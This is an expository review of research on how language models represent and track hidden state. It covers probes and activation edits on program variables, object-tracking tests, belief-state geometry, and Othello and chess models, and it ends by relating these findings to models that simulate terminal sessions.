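Suppose a researcher wants to use a probe, a small classifier, to find out whether a model has worked out the value of `b` after this program:

```
a, b, c = 6, 6, 8
a, b, c = b, c, a
```

To test whether a model's activations contain the value of a program variable `b`, a researcher can train a classifier called a probe. The researcher runs the model on thousands of similar programs without changing its weights, and saves the activations of one layer at the last token of each program. Running the programs in Python gives the true values of `b`. The researcher trains the probe to predict these values from the saved activations, then tests it on new programs. Most probes are linear, so they can only compare weighted sums of the activations. If the probe does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about `b`.

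The program's text also contains enough information to calculate `b`, and a network that merely copied the text into its activations would preserve that information. A powerful probe trained on the right answers could then learn to do the calculation itself, so its high accuracy would be evidence about the probe and not the model. Linear probes reduce this risk, and researchers also compare their results with those from a probe on an untrained network. Even if the model did compute `b`, it might never use the value.

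Researchers can test whether a model uses the activations that seem to hold a variable's value by replacing them. They run the model on two programs, where `b` ends up as 3 only in the second. They then save the activations that seem to hold `b` in the second run and paste them into the first. If the model now answers 3 for `b` in the first program but gives the same `a` and `c` as before, those activations carried the value of `b` to the output. The output has to change in this specific way, because damage almost anywhere in a network can change it somehow.

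### Beakers and a text adventure

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used both tools on BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned the models on two kinds of document. One describes beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other is a transcript of a text adventure game, in which a player's commands alternate with the game's replies. They then tested whether a linear probe could recover the contents of every beaker, or facts about the game such as whether the key is in the chest.

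For T5, the probe got everything about a given beaker right 75.5% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming that no beaker ever changes gives 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained network gets 64.9%. The researchers also counted how often the probe got the whole situation right:

| Source of the prediction | All beakers right | Whole game state right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3% | 53.8% |
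| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 0.0% | 9.7% |

Pretraining accounts for most of the difference. Networks trained only on the game transcripts reached at most 14.4%, while T5 with no training on the game reached 38.9%. T5 was pretrained on C4, whose line filter removed most interpreter sessions, so it seems to have learned to follow simple state changes mainly from prose.

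Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts that start with the same beakers, then emptied the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They took T5's activations for the first text and replaced the ones for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. This mixture, which no real text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. T5 then wrote instructions that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. T5 was therefore using the information about the beakers in its activations, at least in part, when it wrote the instructions.

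The edit worked on words near the start of the text, before the instruction that emptied the beaker. This is possible because the encoders in BART and T5 process the whole text in both directions. Most current language models process text from left to right, so later text can't change an earlier token's activations, and they have to track changes in some other way.

### States that no training text showed

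The beaker texts name the liquids and amounts, but Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested states that never appeared in the training text. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. Its five commands make the robot step forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training document gave five starting grids and the grid that resulted from each, then a program of six to ten commands that produced those results. The grids showed where the robot was at the start and end of the program, but no document recorded where it was between commands.

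Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 such documents, with ordinary next-token prediction. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. As it wrote, probes read from its activations where the robot would be at that point in the program, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it.

To check whether the probes were computing the robot's positions themselves instead of reading them from the model's activations, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and programs but changed what the commands mean. They recomputed the robot's positions under the new rules and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations held only a list of the commands written so far, the false rules should be as easy for a probe to learn as the true ones.

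| Rules the probe had to learn | Linear probe | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rules | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right turns swapped | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| Every command given another meaning | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

Each figure combines the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles. The probes were consistently less accurate on the false rules, so the activations probably contain something about the robot's real state, but the gap is modest. The strongest probe scored 82.3% on the true rules and 76.1% on rules the model was never trained on, so most of the 82.3% is weak evidence about the model. Swapping left and right makes little difference because the new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one.

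In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90% while the probes became steadily more accurate, which supports Jin and Rinard's interpretation. But this is only a correlation. Jin and Rinard changed the rules, not the activations, so their experiment doesn't show that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command.

### Objects in boxes

Researchers have also studied state tracking from the outside, by asking a model where things are after a series of changes. The standard test describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations. Here is a shorter version:

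```
Box 0 contains the key, Box 1 contains the map and the cup,
Box 2 contains the hat. Remove the cup from Box 1.
Move the hat from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains ...
```

The answer is the map and the hat. No operation changes Box 0, so a model can answer a question about it by copying. This makes overall scores misleading. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama model got 97.9% of the unchanged boxes right and 4.3% of the others.

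Kim and Schuster (2023) tried the test on Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Only the GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had pretrained on large amounts of code, could follow the changes. Fine-tuned T5 could learn the task to some extent, even with new objects and longer lists of operations. Kim and Schuster concluded that pretraining on text alone doesn't produce the ability, but OpenAI had disclosed too little about its models to show that code was the cause.

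Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore compared open models with versions of the same models that had been trained further on code. They scored the models separately for each number of operations that had affected the box. They also compared them with a guesser that chooses at most three objects at random from those mentioned together with the box.

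Code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It helped the smallest Llama 2 model and Gemma much less. With or without code training, the small Llama 2 models did no better than the guesser once a box had changed, and the Gemma models did no better after more than two changes. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

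This is the most direct evidence that the contents of a corpus affect state tracking, but other explanations are possible. The code models were also trained on far more text, about 500 billion extra tokens for Code Llama and two trillion for DeepSeek-Coder, and nobody trained comparison models on the same amount of extra prose. Extra training on mathematics gave little or no gain, which suggests that structured text in general isn't enough, but this is weak evidence because some of the mathematics datasets were tiny by comparison.

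It is also unclear which part of the code would help. Kim and Schuster suggested that a model has to keep track of variables to write correct code. If so, the useful part would be author text, because the model would be predicting the programmer's next line. If the companies filtered their code as the StarCoder teams did, it contained little program output. The result therefore doesn't show that interpreter output or logs teach a model to track state.

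Drożdż and Heilbron doubt that tracking needs so much code or so large a model. Their program generates very short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. For each story, they tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation that takes an object from the right place than to one that takes it from the wrong place. People, with limited time to read and answer, chose correctly 79.3% of the time. Among the open Pythia models, one with 410 million parameters reached that level and one with 12 billion scored 89.6%. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "kel" changed scores by at most three percentage points.

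The stories are easier than the boxes in one important respect. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is always the last place the story connects with the object, so a model can find it by looking up one sentence. A question about what a box contains may require combining several sentences. The result is also weak evidence about the role of code, because the training data for both families of smaller models included some. Drożdż and Heilbron say that settling this would require comparing training with and without code, or tracing the influence of particular training data.

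### Looking up the state when the question comes

These scores don't show how a model finds the answer. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B during the boxes test. They wanted to find out whether the models update a record of all seven boxes as they read, or collect the relevant facts only when they reach the question.

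Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the answer. One set predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, its accuracy in Code Llama was below 30%, against about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box the question asked about, and its accuracy was almost 90%, against 50% for guessing. Probes on the activations at the end of the last operation also did not recover the full state, and they found no sign that the model processed the operations one by one in successive layers. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the difference between the two sets is large.

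The model therefore seems to gather information about a box by looking back over the whole text. This makes removals harder to handle, because the removed object is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that Code Llama attaches something like a "removed" tag to the object in the instruction that removes it, and later becomes less likely to name that object. When they erased the tag from the activations at the object's name, the model started to list the object again. Erasing it at the box number made no difference, so the tag marks the object as removed without identifying the box.

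This works in the original test because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted it would fail in three new situations and wrote 300 examples of each. The table gives the share of examples in which the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
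| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a little unfair, since a person might also take the instruction as a slip and remove the hat, but the second is unambiguous. Erasing the tag in a single layer brought the pill back in almost three quarters of the failures for both models. Work on a network's internals rarely predicts mistakes that ordinary testing had missed, so these predictions make the account much more convincing than the probes alone would. The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, so some may disappear with scale.

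The same habit could cause errors in a simulated terminal. If a session deletes `config.yaml` from one folder, a model that tags only the file name might also leave it out when listing another folder that has its own `config.yaml`. Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Shortcuts through a long sequence

Looking things up at the end works when each instruction names the object it affects. It fails for the permutation task from the previous section, where each line shuffles the values of several variables without giving the values. On a long input, a transformer also can't apply the shuffles one at a time using one layer per step, because it has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of tokens it reads.

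Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A *shortcut* finds the state after T steps with far fewer than T layers. They proved that a transformer of reasonable size can always do this with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. The trick is to combine the steps with one another before applying them to anything:

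```
line 1         a, b, c = b, c, a
line 2         a, b, c = b, a, c
both at once   a, b, c = c, b, a
```

The third line has the same effect as the other two together and doesn't depend on what the variables hold. A network can combine lines 1 and 2, lines 3 and 4, and so on, all in one layer. The next layer combines the pairs into groups of four, and continuing this way, 128 shuffles take seven layers.

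Some machines need even fewer layers. A single layer can tell whether a light that started off is on after any number of switch presses, by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues also showed that two layers are enough to track a position along a corridor with a wall at each end, however many moves there are. But no fixed number of layers can track shuffles of five or more things at every sequence length, unless two classes of circuit that computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

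Liu and colleagues found that transformers learn shortcuts with standard training, but these often fail on sequences longer than those in training. Networks trained to write out the intermediate states learned the step-by-step method instead. This fits the results for execution traces, where the text itself carries the state from one line to the next.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, then looked at which shortcuts trained networks use. They took GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes and trained them on up to a million sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every shuffle.

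Each possible method leaves different traces in the activations. If a network combines shuffles in pairs, then fours, then eights, a probe should be able to read the state after sequences roughly twice as long with each deeper layer. For the intervention, the researchers ran the model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first shuffle. They then pasted activations from the original run into the copy, up to some position in one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. With the pairwise method, they should need to paste a much longer stretch in deeper layers, because the effect of the first shuffle has moved further along the sequence.

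Both tools showed this pattern, and neither found signs of step-by-step simulation. Some of the networks also used a trick that takes less computation. Any shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, and a network can work out in its early layers whether the total is odd or even, as with the light switch. This rules out half the possible arrangements, or 60 of the 120 for five objects. The network then finds the right one among the rest by combining groups.

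The networks that used the odd-or-even trick generally did worse on longer sequences. Which method a network learned sometimes depended only on the order of its training examples. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the plain method, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the odd-or-even trick.

Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy fell steeply. The number of layers doesn't explain this, because 12 layers, with one round per layer, could in principle combine 4,096 shuffles. The networks had apparently learned a method that works for the lengths they had seen rather than the general rule. A model's perfect score on short programs is therefore weak evidence that it will handle longer ones, even when probes show that it has the right state.

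Li, Guo and Andreas trained their networks specifically on shuffles, and left open whether language models use the same methods for ordinary text. Tang and colleagues found no such grouping in the boxes test. They suspect this is because its instructions name the objects, which makes the relevant ones easy to look up.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tracking problems by the kind of updates they involve, which helps make sense of the difference. In the easiest problems, values never change once set, so a model only has to find them. At the next level, each update writes a fixed value, such as `x = 7`, and the most recent write to `x` gives its current value. Harder problems let variables affect one another in limited ways, and the hardest allow any finite set of states and updates. The box instructions seem to belong with the fixed-value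 problems, and shuffles of five variables belong with the hardest. A log that reports a server's current temperature every minute is also near the easy end, so a model could predict much of it without learning to track the interacting variables in a program.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In all these tests, the text determines the state exactly. When a text leaves several states possible, theorists call the probabilities a reader assigns to them a *belief state*.

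Suppose a server is always normal, overloaded or failing, and each minute it writes either "ok" or "timeout" to its log. The chance of a timeout is 10% when the server is normal, 50% when overloaded and 90% when failing. From one minute to the next, it has an 80% chance of staying in the same state and a 10% chance of moving to each of the other two.

| | Normal | Overloaded | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
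| Before any line | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After reading "timeout" | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| One minute later, before the next line | 15% | 33% | 52% |

A reader who makes this calculation gives another timeout a 65% probability, up from 50% at the start. Each further line changes the reader's belief. That belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the successive beliefs over a log form a path.

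*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on the output of Mess3, a process of this kind with three hidden states. The network received only the tokens and learned to predict the next one. The points that an ideal reader's beliefs can reach form a fractal, a shape that contains smaller distorted copies of itself, because each new token squeezes all the possible beliefs into a smaller region. A linear map fitted from the network's activations to the triangle closely reproduced this fractal. Networks that reproduced it better also had a lower loss.

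A probe can produce structure that the activations lack, but a linear map would have trouble producing such an intricate shape unless the activations already contained something close to it. The result also means that ordinary next-token training can teach a network to represent its uncertainty about a hidden state, as well as a state it can work out exactly. If something similar happens in large models, the first lines of a terminal session would shift the model's belief about which version of Python is running. However, a real computer has far more states than Mess3, which has only three.

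The network seems to reach these beliefs differently from the ideal reader, who updates them one token at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined activations partway through transformers trained on Mess3, just after the network had combined information from earlier tokens. It does this by adding up contributions from all the earlier tokens in parallel, giving distant tokens less weight. The resulting points also form a fractal, but its shape is markedly different from the correct one. Only the final layer's output matches the beliefs that the exact calculation would give.

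## What models learn from records of board-game moves

Board games have far more possible states than Mess3. A position depends on every move so far, but a short program can calculate it exactly, so researchers can check what a network has computed after any move of any game.

The usual record of a game lists the moves and never shows the board. In Othello, two players take turns putting discs on a board of 8 by 8 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One of Black's four possible opening moves is E3:

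```
       before E3      after E3
       C D E F        C D E F
  3    . . . .        . . B .
  4    . B W .        . B B .
  5    . W B .        . W B .
  6    . . . .        . . . .
```

The record of this move is just `E3`. It doesn't include the change of the disc on E4 from white to black. A model can learn about that change only indirectly, through its effect on which moves are legal later.

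An Othello record contains the players' moves but, unlike a terminal session, no replies from the environment, so its loss contains only policy terms. Each term still depends on the board, because the rules determine which moves are legal in the current position and the player chooses among them. A model that predicts tournament games can lower its loss by learning the rules, how strong players choose moves, or both.

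Researchers can generate game records with a program that picks legal moves uniformly at random, which leaves no player to imitate. If eight moves are legal, the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of three bits, and no knowledge of strategy can reduce that loss. Whatever a model learns from these games must therefore concern the rules and the position.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on records of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and the researchers gave it no information that the squares form a grid. They trained one version on 20 million random games and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 tournament games, keeping the rest for testing.

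They then checked whether each network's most probable move was legal at every point of games it had not seen. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on tournament games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another network on 20 million random games that never opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

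Li and colleagues next trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A two-layer probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong at the network's best layer, against about 26% for the same probe on an untrained network. For the network trained on tournament games, the lowest error rate was 9.4%.

They also adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and wrongly predicted ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Such positions can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from something like a board.

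Edits of this kind also show which squares a prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Predictions by the network trained on tournament games also depended on many other squares, which makes sense if it had learned something about how strong players choose moves.

Researchers who use probes often call such an internal board a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that this is a different sense of the term from a learned simulator. Othello-GPT predicts only the next move and never outputs a board.

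### Mine and theirs

In the first experiments, a linear probe's error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. This poor result suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in some complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the probe's labels, which they changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

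| Method of reading the board | Best accuracy per square |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common colour for that square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The labels "mine" and "yours" are easy to convert to black and white, since "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. But the conversion requires reversing the answer on every other move, which a linear probe can't do because it only adds up evidence. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" has to learn the rules only once.

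Linear directions make the model's representation of the board easy to edit. To change a disc from the opponent's colour to the player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors per position. Nanda and colleagues could also read off which discs the latest move had flipped.

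Even a score of 99.6% needs a baseline, because many squares are easy to predict. A square that a player has used never becomes empty again, and some discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. On the random-game network, the linear probe for mine and theirs reached 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. The baseline is wrong only where discs have flipped, so the activations hold much more than a list of the moves.

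### A player as well as a board

The first chess studies tested models through their predictions, without probes. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2021) used a notation that gives the starting and finishing squares of each move, so `f1b5` takes the piece on f1 to b5. Stopping a record after `f1` tests whether the model predicts a square that this piece can reach. Suppose the piece is a bishop and its own side has a pawn on g2. If the model predicts g1, it probably hasn't tracked the type of piece on f1, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it probably hasn't tracked the pawn.

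"Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking" describes 12-layer transformers trained from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 human games. Some versions had a letter for the type of piece in front of a random share of their training moves. Ending a record with `N`, for example, then tests whether the trained model can locate a knight. With 200,000 games, a model trained this way always predicted a square with the right kind of movable piece, but the smaller training sets weren't enough for this.

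The letters also made the model better at predicting moves, although the test games didn't contain any. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. With 15,000 training games, the letters lowered it from 23.6 to 15.9, a reduction of about 0.57 bits per move. With 200,000 games, they lowered it only from 7.7 to 7.4, or about 0.06 bits per move. A few tokens that describe part of the board seem to help most when records are scarce.

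A chess position typically has around 30 legal moves, so a model that knew only the rules would have a perplexity of roughly 30. With a perplexity of 7.7, the model must also have learned a good deal about which moves people choose. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found both kinds of knowledge inside one network. He trained networks of 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3` and processed one character at a time. The players' moves determine a few characters that nobody chooses, such as the plus sign added to a move that gives check.

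The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, against 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen also edited the network's activations to remove a piece it was about to move, leaving the text unchanged. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. It sometimes blurred the positions of other pieces, which may be why the share isn't higher.

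The network's activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results, but the training text did not include them. A linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Estimating skill helps a model predict moves because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

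To test whether the network used its estimate of the players' skill, Karvonen computed a "skill vector", for example by subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong ones. He then added this vector to the larger network's activations, or subtracted it, while the network played against the lowest level of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

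| Starting position | Wins, unchanged | Wins, skill vector added | Wins, skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

More than 98% of the network's moves stayed legal in all these tests, so the vector changed which moves the network chose but barely affected its ability to play legally. Twenty random moves look like the play of very weak players, so a good predictor should assign more probability to weak moves after them. Karvonen suggests this as one explanation for the low win rate from random starting positions, and it fits the large gain from the vector. The network could still recover much of its lost strength, but the random moves had led it to imitate weaker players.

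This is the average over goals from the factorisation of the loss, with skill in place of the goal. The network estimates the players' skill from the moves so far and weights its predictions accordingly. The board involves no such uncertainty, because the moves determine it completely. The skill estimate was most accurate in the last layer and the board estimate several layers earlier, so Karvonen proposes that the network first computes the board and some candidate moves, then uses the skill estimate to help choose among them. He didn't test this order directly.

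The chess results also suggest that a network can learn the board from human games. This had been unclear because, as Karvonen reports, linear methods had worked poorly on the Othello-GPT network trained on tournament games. He used about 120 times as many games, which seems to have been enough, although other differences between chess and Othello may also have mattered.

### Different routes to the same position

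In chess, the openings `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6` and `1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5` lead to the same position, so any series of moves that is legal after one is legal after the other. A model that tracks the position correctly should therefore allow the same continuations after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

One test takes two sequences that reach the same state and has the model continue the first. It then checks whether the model also gives every token in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second. The other test takes sequences that reach different states and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are legal in one state and illegal in the other.

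*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* argues that checking only the next move can hide serious failures. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the record and names a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns have room until near the end.

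Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination taken from taxi records, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". The researchers generated routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths under random traffic delays, and as random walks. After training, the models' top prediction was a legal turn almost every time.

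| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Treats the same state alike | Recognises what separates two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

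The faulty maps also led to navigation errors. The shortest-path model normally produced valid routes 99% of the time. That rate fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model was much less affected and still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

These tests are strict, since a model fails on a pair of sequences if a single token in any of 30 sampled continuations falls below the 1% threshold. They also don't separate the model's knowledge of the map from its policy. Someone who knows Manhattan perfectly and always takes the shortest path will almost never turn away from the destination. A model that predicts this person correctly gives such turns very little probability, so the test counts them as legal moves the model has missed. Similarly, chess players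 who open with a knight may prefer different third moves from those who open with a pawn, so a perfect imitator would treat the two openings above differently. Low scores for models trained on purposeful routes or games are therefore weaker evidence of a bad map than they seem.

This objection doesn't explain the detour results, since on a detour the model only had to keep making legal turns until it reached its destination. These results are the best evidence that the shortest-path models lacked a usable map.

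Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on tournament games. When different sequences of moves led to the same position, the random-game version treated them alike 98% of the time and the tournament version 0% of the time. The random-game version's two scores for telling different positions apart were 99% and 100%. When they replaced 1% of moves with other legal ones, only 66% of the tournament version's games stayed legal to the end. At that rate, about 45% of 60-move games would contain a replaced move, so roughly three quarters of those games must have included an illegal move. The random-game version kept at least 96% of its games legal however many moves they replaced.

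The paper's summary, that models in every domain are far less coherent than they appear, therefore doesn't fit Othello-GPT trained on random games. The variety of the records seems to explain the difference. Random play and random walks constantly reach unusual states, as random steering did for Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car. The number of games also differed, by a factor of about 180. But quantity alone probably doesn't explain it, because the model trained on routes with traffic delays had more than ten times as many sequences as the one trained on plain shortest paths and scored no better.

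Vafa and colleagues also gave general-purpose language models small puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, GPT-4 treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time.

### A collection of local rules

Even a network that passes these tests may not work out the board as a person would. Under the rules of Othello, the same procedure applies to every move. The player looks along each line from the new disc to the next disc of their own and flips everything in between. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research post about the random-game network, reports evidence that the network instead uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if the latest move was E3 and the player also has a disc on E5, then E4 belongs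 to that player. The same pattern elsewhere on the board would need its own rule.

The network's estimate for a square also rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if many rules contribute to it. The best guess in the post is that the network learned only these rules, though it may also have learned one compact procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues this work on the same 25-million-parameter network. It uses decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions, to describe what individual neurons respond to.

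Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the 30th move, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end of the game, when there are few empty squares and most are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler cues at once.

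The model represents the board even though it relies on local rules to do so. Probes can read this internal board, edits to it change the model's predictions, and it is nearly always right. One commenter on the post argues that many small rules may be close to the best this design can do. Eight layers can't replay 60 moves one at a time, the same limit that led other transformers to use shortcuts on long series of shuffles. Another comment suggests studying whether longer training would replace the rules with a general method, as sometimes happens when a network first memorises its examples and much later learns the pattern behind them.

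The two accounts predict different results on rare positions. A general procedure should work there too, while separate rules should fail where training gave few examples, perhaps on moves that flip long lines in several directions at once. The edits to impossible boards don't show which account is right, because they test how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, and the local rules concern how it gets from the moves to the board. The legal-move rate isn't very informative either, because the network needs to find only one legal move to score.

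### More models and other tests

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on nearly 24 million random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. After training on the full set of tournament games, the rates ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%. Pretraining on ordinary text often increased the error rate. On tournament games, 13.6% of GPT-2's top moves were illegal with pretraining, compared with 5.6% without it.

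Yuan and Søgaard also fitted a map that turns one model's activations into another's, and found similarities between 69% and 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide, because no one supplies the right answers during training. The evidence looks weaker to me than they suggest.

After training on only 20,000 games each, the compared models chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time on random games. Two such networks could resemble each other because both keep track of the move number and the latest moves, even if neither represents the board accurately.

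They also had the models produce two moves in a row. For models not pretrained on text, the error rate rose to 2.8–5.5% on random games, even with the full training set, and to 22–28% on tournament games. The result for random games is hard to explain, because any legal move leads to another ordinary position, so the second move should be about as easy as the first. It also seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that the random-game Othello-GPT can finish whole games.

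For chess, *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) tests how well general language models work out a position from a record of moves, by comparing the legal moves in the position they produce with those in the true one. A misplaced pawn that leaves the legal moves unchanged therefore lowers the score less than a misplaced queen. The models had trouble keeping a coherent position over long records. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses 10 million games to compare how well different network designs recover the exact board. Its notation gives only the starting and finishing squares of each move. This is harder to follow than it looks, because a move such as `f1b5` works like the assignment `b5 = f1`. It moves whatever is on f1 without naming it, so the reader has to know the earlier state, as with shuffled variables.

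### From boards to terminals

The Othello and chess results show that a network can recover a state the text never displays, as long as later tokens depend on it. Program output should be easier to learn from in one respect, because the program's replies appear in the text and training corrects each wrong prediction directly, while an Othello network has to infer a flipped disc from much later moves. The piece letters in the chess records suggest that even an occasional printed value helps.

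Posted terminal sessions resemble tournament games more than random ones, because people type commands for a purpose and seldom try odd ones just to see what happens. A model could learn to predict ordinary sessions well and still go wrong after an unusual command, as the version of Othello-GPT trained on tournament games did after a replaced move. Data that researchers generate with random commands, such as Beck and colleagues' debugger sessions, should reduce this risk.

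Game records also provide much more training data for each set of rules. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of about 60 moves, or 1.2 billion tokens, all under one set of rules. The structured notebooks in StarCoder2's corpus contain 14.7 billion tokens, but these are spread across every library and dataset the notebooks use. Even a large amount of data about one environment may not be enough. The model trained on random walks through Manhattan had 4.7 billion tokens, nearly half a million for each street, and still treated the same state differently half the time.

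Othello is also closed and deterministic. It has 64 squares with three possible contents each, and the board changes only when a player moves, whereas a terminal's output depends on much that the text doesn't show, including the software version. The rule sets in *MetaOthello* resemble different versions of a program, because the same moves lead to different boards under different rules. A model then has to work out which rules apply as well as where the discs are.

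The tests used on board-game models carry over to other environments better than the scores do. Creating `a.txt` and then `b.txt` leaves a folder with the same two files as creating them in the opposite order, so a model that simulates a terminal should predict the same output from `ls` either way. The files' creation times would differ, though, so `ls -t`, which sorts files by time, should list them in a different order. A model that treated the two sessions as identical would get one of them wrong.

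## Masking or training on environment tokens when fine-tuning agents

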